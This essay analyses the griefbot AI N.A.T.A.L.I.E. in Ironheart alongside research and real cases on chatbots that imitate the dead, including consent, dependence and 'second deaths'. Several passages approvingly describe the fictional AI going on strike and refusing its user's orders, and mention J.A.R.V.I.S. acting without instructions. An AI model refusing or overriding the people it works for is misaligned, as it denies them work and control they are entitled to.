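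N.A.T.A.L.I.E.'s erasure is an accident. Zelma proposes magic because Riri can't find anything else strong enough to run the new suit. As the suit starts up, the AI begins to fade, and Zelma suggests that the suit may not be able to hold both the AI and the magic. Riri tries to tether N.A.T.A.L.I.E. to her laptop but is too late. The fair criticism of Riri is that she was careless. In Laughing Place's account, the team argues about whether stealing power from a demon is a good idea, but nobody asks what it might do to the one member who lives in the suit. Moving the AI to the laptop before the test would have been a sensible precaution, and Riri's fondness for N.A.T.A.L.I.E. doesn't excuse the oversight.

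Riri then fails to make N.A.T.A.L.I.E. again. An ordinary assistant would be replaceable, since anyone with the same program and the same data could install another. Her failure suggests that the AI depended on something she couldn't repeat, perhaps her state of mind on the night of the scan. By the end of the fifth episode she has talked about the shooting and made up with her mother, and a new scan might not find the same grief to work with. The magic may also have damaged something, or she may never have understood her own program. (The plot needs her to fail, too, or she would have less reason to listen to Mephisto.)

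But being irreplaceable doesn't make something a moral patient. The only recording of a dead singer is irreplaceable, but it can't be wronged. The failure to bring N.A.T.A.L.I.E. back matters because whatever interest the AI had in continuing is now lost for good. If Riri could have restored it from a backup, with its memories of the past few weeks, the accident might have been more like a long sleep. Even a successful second scan would probably have produced another AI that knew the quarrel only from Riri's side and didn't remember the rooftop, because Riri was never there.

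### Marvel's other assistants

The first AI assistant in *Ironheart*, TRVOR, is a tool provided by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It flies Riri's suit towards Chicago after her expulsion, but the institute cuts off her access on the way. The suit freezes and she crashes in Bronzeville, on the city's South Side. TRVOR stops helping her because the institute controls it, not because it has turned against her. No university can switch off her next assistant, N.A.T.A.L.I.E., and Riri soon finds that she can't easily do so either.

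Before the series came out, Popverse described N.A.T.A.L.I.E. as a successor to J.A.R.V.I.S. and F.R.I.D.A.Y., Stark's assistants in the films. The Source's *Inside Ironheart* likewise compared it with the Stark AI in the comics, as a new version of the "voice in the helmet". N.A.T.A.L.I.E. does the same job, but its relationship with Riri Williams is different. Stark's assistants tease and warn him, but they generally do what he wants and don't ask for a day off.

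J.A.R.V.I.S. is hard to classify as a person or a tool. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), the hostile AI Ultron seems to destroy it, but J.A.R.V.I.S. has scattered itself across the internet, where it keeps Ultron away from nuclear launch codes without instructions from Stark. Stark then uses it to help create Vision, an artificial man whom the other heroes accept as a colleague. Vision's status is still disputed after his death. In *WandaVision* (2021), a government agency takes his body apart as a valuable weapon, while Wanda Maximoff, who loved him, asks to bury it.

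*VisionQuest* (2026) continues Vision's story. *'VisionQuest' Ep. 1-4 Review* (Jordan, 2026) finds that the series opens with love, loss and grief, and that it builds on a line from *WandaVision* describing grief as love that perseveres. The series also gives the older assistants human avatars, some of them with human origins. J.A.R.V.I.S. is played by James D'Arcy, who had played the Stark family's butler Edwin Jarvis in *Agent Carter*. N.A.T.A.L.I.E. is therefore less of an exception among Marvel's AIs in looking like a particular human being. This resemblance doesn't settle any AI's moral status. An avatar with a butler's face could have no more inner life than a portrait of him, and Vision, who resembles no earlier person in particular, perhaps has the strongest claim to moral status among these AIs.

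### Servant or friend

Modelling an assistant on a butler presents it as a servant. Afrofuturism, a term the critic Mark Dery coined in the 1990s for Black art and writing about technology and the future, suggests another way to look at N.A.T.A.L.I.E. In an Afrofuturist reading, *Ironheart* replaces the obedient machine servant with a Black woman's friend, who has a sense of humour, opinions about Riri's choices and a shared past with her.

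Media scholar Golden Marie Owens's work helps explain why that would matter. University of Washington's *Sound Studies* (2025), a podcast episode featuring Owens, notes that most virtual assistants sound like white women. Her *Hey Google, Talk Like Issa* (2023), published by Sounding Out!, connects assistants with Black voices to the history of racial labour. The University of Washington also lists two 2025 articles by Owens, one about racialised servitude in the cartoon *The Jetsons* and one that links the film *Her* to the "mammy", the stereotype of a Black woman devoted to a white family's needs. Against this background, having a Black AI refuse to be anyone's genie is a pointed choice.

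Who uses the AI matters as well as what it sounds like. Riri is a Black inventor, and Scott notes that the series surrounds her with a support system of mostly Black women in place of Stark. Ross told the same writer, for *Did Ironheart Just Hit Rock Bottom?*, that the first season is full of examples of sisterhood and that Riri struggles with the idea that she can't do everything alone. Such friendship is supposed to be mutual, and the strike in the third episode is important to this reading because it shows that N.A.T.A.L.I.E. wants something back.

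This reading doesn't entirely fit the rest of the plot. N.A.T.A.L.I.E. flies the suit, soothes Riri's panic, saves her life more than once and helps her make peace with her family. Riri does give it an apology and a day out, but N.A.T.A.L.I.E. does most of the caring. The AI then disappears when the armour gets a better source of power. Nobody planned this exchange, and Riri would have undone it if she could, but the outcome is much the same as it might have been for a servant.

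## What griefbots do to the living, and what is owed to the dead

N.A.T.A.L.I.E. takes good care of Riri, but a copy of a dead friend could comfort a mourner and still be bad for her. It could also help her but be unfair to the friend or the friend's family. In the series, three mourners meet the AI and react very differently.

The AI comforts Riri by calming her panic, joking with her about old times and keeping her company while she pushes nearly everyone else away. But having Natalie's voice in her helmet also lets her put off learning to live without Natalie. By the time she loses the AI, she seems to depend on it. She tries to build it again, then goes after a demon's cloak against the advice of her family and friends.

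Riri's mother, Ronnie, welcomes the AI and asks for a copy of her dead husband, Gary, the same night. Robots Over Dinosaurs found it hard to believe that a grieving mother would accept a replica so readily, but *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes a South Korean mother who met a virtual-reality version of her dead young daughter, built for her by a media company. Nineteen million people have streamed the video. Oddly, neither Ronnie nor Riri wonders whether Gary would have wanted to be copied.

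Xavier is horrified by the AI copy of his sister. The philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler, whom Coda Story interviewed, call the revulsion some people feel at talking to the dead through a chatbot "the ick factor". Disgust alone is a weak argument, since people often get used to things that once disgusted them. But Xavier also objects that nobody asked him before making the copy and bringing him to meet it, and that objection would still hold if he got used to the AI.

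### What users report

For *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues interviewed ten mourners, nine of them men, who used chatbots. The researchers found them through Facebook, Reddit and chatbot forums. Only five had talked to a simulation of the person they had lost. The others used a chatbot as a friend or, in one widower's case, a romantic partner.

Almost all of them spoke well of the experience. One man who had never been close to his father had the conversation they had missed, and found it "strangely therapeutic". A woman who simulated her father was glad not to wear out her friends by repeating herself, although she thought talking to friends and family worked better. Some complained of replies that made no sense, which is upsetting when the user is trying to talk about a death. Xygkou told Undark (2024) that most of the ten used the characters for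 less than a year, as "a transitional stage" while their grief was at its worst. One man, though, turned to a simulation of his fiancée eight years after she died.

Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, spoke to 26 people in China who had used a griefbot for at least a month, a few of them for two years. Seventeen used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, and hadn't needed a specialist company. Most reported relief. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the copy of her grandmother, she felt forgiven, though she knew it wasn't real. Another compared her AI grandmother to a crutch that could hold her up for a moment. Many were wary of relying on the bots too much, and a bot's mistake about the past could abruptly remind them they were talking to software.

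Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, ran a more controlled study. Sixteen mourners chatted with two versions of someone they had lost, for about 20 minutes per version. One version spoke as the dead person ("I love tulips"), and the other spoke about them ("Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip"). The researchers varied the order. An operator pasted each message into ChatGPT, checked the reply and sent it back over Zoom, which took at least a minute per message.

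Most participants preferred the version that spoke as the dead person, and one felt she was getting closure she had badly needed. Another found it "almost too real" and preferred the third-person version. Many called even the third-person narrator "grandma" or "grandpa", which is a problem for designers who hope careful wording will keep users at a safe distance.

Participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was accurate. One man stopped believing in the bot simulating his stepfather after it used a greeting his stepfather never would have, even though it had his background right. N.A.T.A.L.I.E. would probably do very well by this standard, because Riri remembers exactly how Natalie talked.

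Several participants worried about what would happen if they kept talking to the griefbots. One said he might not like the person he would become. Another found her own conversation moving but feared that her brother, who was still asking why the death had happened, would never get an answer that satisfied him. Manning and colleagues note that participants mostly worried about others, not themselves. They may have been right about their relatives, or may have found it easier to imagine someone else becoming dependent.

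### What small samples can't show

These interviews are good evidence that griefbots comfort some people, but they can't establish how often the bots do harm. Xygkou and colleagues report that about one bereaved person in ten develops prolonged grief disorder, in which grief stays intense and disabling for more than six or even twelve months. If griefbots harmed exactly those people, a random sample of ten users would still include none of them about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). A random sample of five, the number who had used a simulation of the dead in the 2023 study, would include none of them about 59 per cent of the time.

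The real samples weren't random, which makes the problem worse. People who try a griefbot for one evening, feel sick and delete it are unlikely to answer an advertisement for chatbot users, and Li and Lan's one-month minimum would have excluded them anyway. Manning's team recruited only people willing to talk to a copy and saw each of them once, so nobody in that study had time to become dependent.

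The three studies also had no comparison groups. A widow who feels better after six months with a griefbot might have felt better anyway, or got the same relief from writing letters to her husband, which some grief therapists already recommend. A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning mourners to a griefbot or to letter-writing and measuring their grief on a standard scale over a year or two. We most need to know about the people most at risk, but the trial would have to exclude them or watch them closely.

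### When the dead answer back

Many therapists used to think that mourners had to detach from the dead to recover. Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman challenged this in *Continuing Bonds* (1996), arguing that mourners often keep a relationship with the person they have lost and that this can be a healthy part of grief. A man might talk to his wife at her grave about their daughter's exams, or ask himself what she would have said about the new kitchen.

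A griefbot could be another way of doing this. The man who simulated his fiancée told Xygkou's team that he used the bot to refresh his memory of her, so that he could connect with that memory rather than with a bot.

Morris and Brubaker point out that people who talk to the dead at a graveside imagine the replies, and that nobody knows how a copy that really answers will affect grief. An imagined answer can only draw on what the mourner knows or believes about the dead person, but a griefbot's answer can go beyond that. When one of the women in Li and Lan's study showed an old photograph to an AI version of her grandmother, the bot replied with a story about a windy day and a scarf. She couldn't remember any such day and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the bot had invented it.

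Users can also change the copy to suit themselves. One woman corrected her AI father when he didn't sound right, and said she was gradually forgetting his sternness because she didn't want him to be like that. Families have always remembered the dead as gentler than they were, but a griefbot, unlike a photograph of a stern man, can become as gentle as its user wants.

Unlike a gravestone, a griefbot can also start a conversation. N.A.T.A.L.I.E., for example, appears in Riri's helmet in the middle of a robbery. The psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut describe healthy grieving as moving back and forth between facing the loss and getting on with life. Morris and Brubaker worry that a griefbot that sends notifications would take some control of this away from the mourner.

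The technology ethicist Nora Lindemann, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. ‘Ghost’ of a Deceased Loved One?* (2026), warns that users may not need to accept and adjust to a world without the person and can live in a "somewhat pretend, in-between stage". The interviews seem at first to counter this concern, because the mourners in the 2023 study knew very well that they were talking to software.

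However, accepting a death involves more than believing that it happened. A man can know that his wife is dead and still spend every evening talking to her copy instead of seeing his friends. Riri never forgets that Natalie died, but she still makes a bargain with a demon. Evidence about how users spend their time would be more useful. The widower in Xygkou's study started going out to restaurants with his parents again, which is encouraging, but his chatbot was a new companion, not a copy of his wife.

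Morris and Brubaker also warn of "second deaths", when a mourner loses the copy too. This could happen if a company fails, a family can't keep up the payments or the software no longer runs. Project December, the service that several people in the 2023 study used, had to shut down for a time after OpenAI withdrew access to the model behind it. Riri's second loss is as sudden as her first, and she takes it very badly. Her case suggests that a copy can postpone the worst of grief without reducing it, though she is a fictional character written to suffer, and a real mourner might cope better.

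### What the dead agreed to

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, distinguish three roles in a griefbot. The data donor is the person whose messages and recordings go into it. The data recipient holds that material after the donor's death, and the service interactant talks to the griefbot. They recommend that both the donor and the interactant consent.

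The living should have a say. In one of the paper's invented cases, a dying parent secretly pays for a copy of themselves, and their adult child, who wants nothing to do with it, then gets a stream of messages from it. Only the parent consented. Xavier is in much the same position as the child, except that Natalie hadn't agreed to anything either.

Nobody can obtain consent from the dead, as Hollanek told the Polish news agency PAP (Polskie Radio, 2025), but people can give it while they are alive. Morris and Brubaker distinguish copies that people make of themselves from copies that others make of them, with or without permission, and suggest that people could give permission in a will. But people who die young and suddenly have rarely thought about this, and Natalie had no reason to leave instructions about artificial intelligence.

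Riri might reply that she used only her own memories, and that nobody needs a dead friend's permission to remember her or write a memoir about her. This is a fair defence of the scan, particularly as the likeness was an accident, but it is less convincing once the AI talks to other people with Natalie's face and voice. Readers of a memoir would know they were getting Riri's account of Natalie, whereas N.A.T.A.L.I.E. can make a promise to Ronnie or quarrel with Xavier in what sounds like Natalie's own voice.

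One way to respect the dead is to limit a copy to words they left behind. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had a chatbot made of his late father, Fred, that answers questions only with exact quotations from Fred's writings and other records. This probably makes conversation frustrating, but it keeps the chatbot from giving Fred opinions he never expressed. OpenAI's 2023 rules required a chatbot imitating a real person to have either that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated", with an exception for historical public figures. A label protects the user from being fooled, but does little for a dead woman who would have hated being imitated.

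If the dead person left no instructions, the family has to decide, and families disagree. Some of Manning's participants asked who should be allowed to authorise a copy or talk to one. Giving every relative a veto would let a distant cousin take away a widow's only comfort. Letting the person with the messages decide would leave Xavier with no protection at all. It seems reasonable to treat private use more leniently than showing the copy to others. Xavier has a strong claim never to meet the AI unless he chooses to, and a good claim to object if Riri shows it to the neighbours. His claim to have it deleted is weaker, unless he knows that Natalie would have wanted that. (Whether deletion would wrong the AI is a further question, which real griefbots don't yet raise so sharply.)

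Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would restrict these services to adults. But one man in Xygkou's study, who had built a simulation of his father, now uses it mainly to help his daughters get to know their grandfather. He sits with the older girl and explains whatever the simulation can't. An adults-only rule would stop this along with much less careful uses.

Somebody also has to decide when a copy should end. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want companies to have sensitive procedures for retiring them, and Morris and Brubaker suggest that some copies might be meant to last only through the early period of grief. Planning an ending would give mourners a chance to say goodbye, which many never had with the person and which Riri doesn't get with N.A.T.A.L.I.E.

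### Chris Pelkey and Joaquin Oliver

Two American families who, like Riri, had lost someone to gunfire faced these questions in public in 2025. Chris Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, was killed in a road-rage shooting in Arizona in November 2021. At the gunman's sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video of an AI likeness of him addressing the court. According to Robots Over Dinosaurs, which cites Rolling Stone, this was the first known use of AI to deliver a victim's statement in an American court.

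The video couldn't answer questions, so it wasn't a griefbot. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script. His likeness told viewers at the start that it was made with AI, then forgave his killer. Wales hadn't forgiven the killer and asked for the maximum sentence, so she wasn't simply using her brother to repeat her own views. She tried to write what he would have said, and people who knew him thought she had got it right.

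Still, they were her words. The judge would have received the same information if she had read them out herself as her best guess at what Chris would have wanted. The face and voice added emotional force in a courtroom where a man's liberty was at stake. The judge said he loved the video and had heard forgiveness in it, then imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years. The likeness doesn't seem to have won the killer any leniency, but a different family could write a script that demanded revenge.

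Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him at his high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. His parents, Manuel and Patricia, became campaigners for gun control. Morris and Brubaker mention activists who re-created the voices of gun victims in early 2024 to plead with legislators, and Joaquin's was one of them. In August 2025, on what would have been his 25th birthday, the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an AI version of him that his parents had made. When Acosta asked about gun violence, it called for stronger gun laws and better mental health support.

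Many viewers were appalled, and some asked why Acosta hadn't interviewed a living survivor. Manuel Oliver defended the project, saying it was the family's idea. He said Patricia spent hours asking the AI questions and loved to hear it say "I love you, Mommy".

It would be harsh to tell a mother she mustn't listen to that at home. The interview is harder to defend, because it presented opinions on public policy as Joaquin's when a language model had produced them. His parents knew him better than anyone and may well be right about what he would think at 25, but he died at 17, and people's politics can change a good deal after that age. The Pelkey video at least had an author who could explain why she chose each sentence, while nobody could do that for the answers Joaquin's likeness gave to Acosta.

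### What the series teaches about griefbots

Critics disagreed about whether *Ironheart* is responsible in its treatment of all this. Isaac Rouse, whose essay appears on Robots Over Dinosaurs, sees the series as another attempt by Hollywood to improve AI's image. He isn't worried that viewers will copy Riri, because people are already using ChatGPT to talk to their dead, and his complaint is that the series doesn't deal with this. If someone as brilliant as Riri can lean on such a crutch, he asks, why wouldn't an ordinary viewer? (He approves of the Pelkey video, however, as a use of AI in the pursuit of justice.)

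The Mashable review republished by Creative Collaboration is much warmer. It calls the series "a bit more hopeful" than "Be Right Back" about grieving with the help of technology, and describes its handling of the ethics as having a "feather-light touch". The review also notes that Riri can count on more people as more of them meet N.A.T.A.L.I.E. This is a good answer to the fear that a copy must isolate its user. N.A.T.A.L.I.E. fetches Xavier when Riri is in trouble, and Ronnie's meeting with it gives mother and daughter something to share.

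The production dates are a partial defence against Rouse. The main shoot ended shortly before ChatGPT came out, so the writers can't have set out to advertise it. But Kuyda had built her chatbot of Mazurenko years earlier, and newspapers had covered Project December in 2021, so the idea of talking to a copy of the dead was already known. A series can also mislead the viewers of 2025 even if its writers didn't mean to.

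The ending is a better defence. Rouse's essay covers only the first three episodes, in which the AI mostly helps Riri. By the end of the sixth, she has lost the AI, failed to rebuild it and accepted a bargain that is spreading dark veins up her arm, so the series hardly advertises griefbots. Yet in the story the fault lies with Mephisto and Riri's refusal to let go, and hardly with the copy. N.A.T.A.L.I.E. remains loyal, funny and usually right, and most viewers probably wanted it back as much as Riri did.

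Rouse therefore has a point, though the main problem is that the series imagines such a good AI, more than that it praises AI. N.A.T.A.L.I.E. argues with Riri, refuses her orders and pushes her towards other people. Users in Li and Lan's study corrected their griefbots until the bots sounded right, and no company was obliged to design them to behave differently. The series is also too easy on Riri over consent. Xavier comes round to working with the AI within an episode, and nobody asks what Natalie would have wanted.
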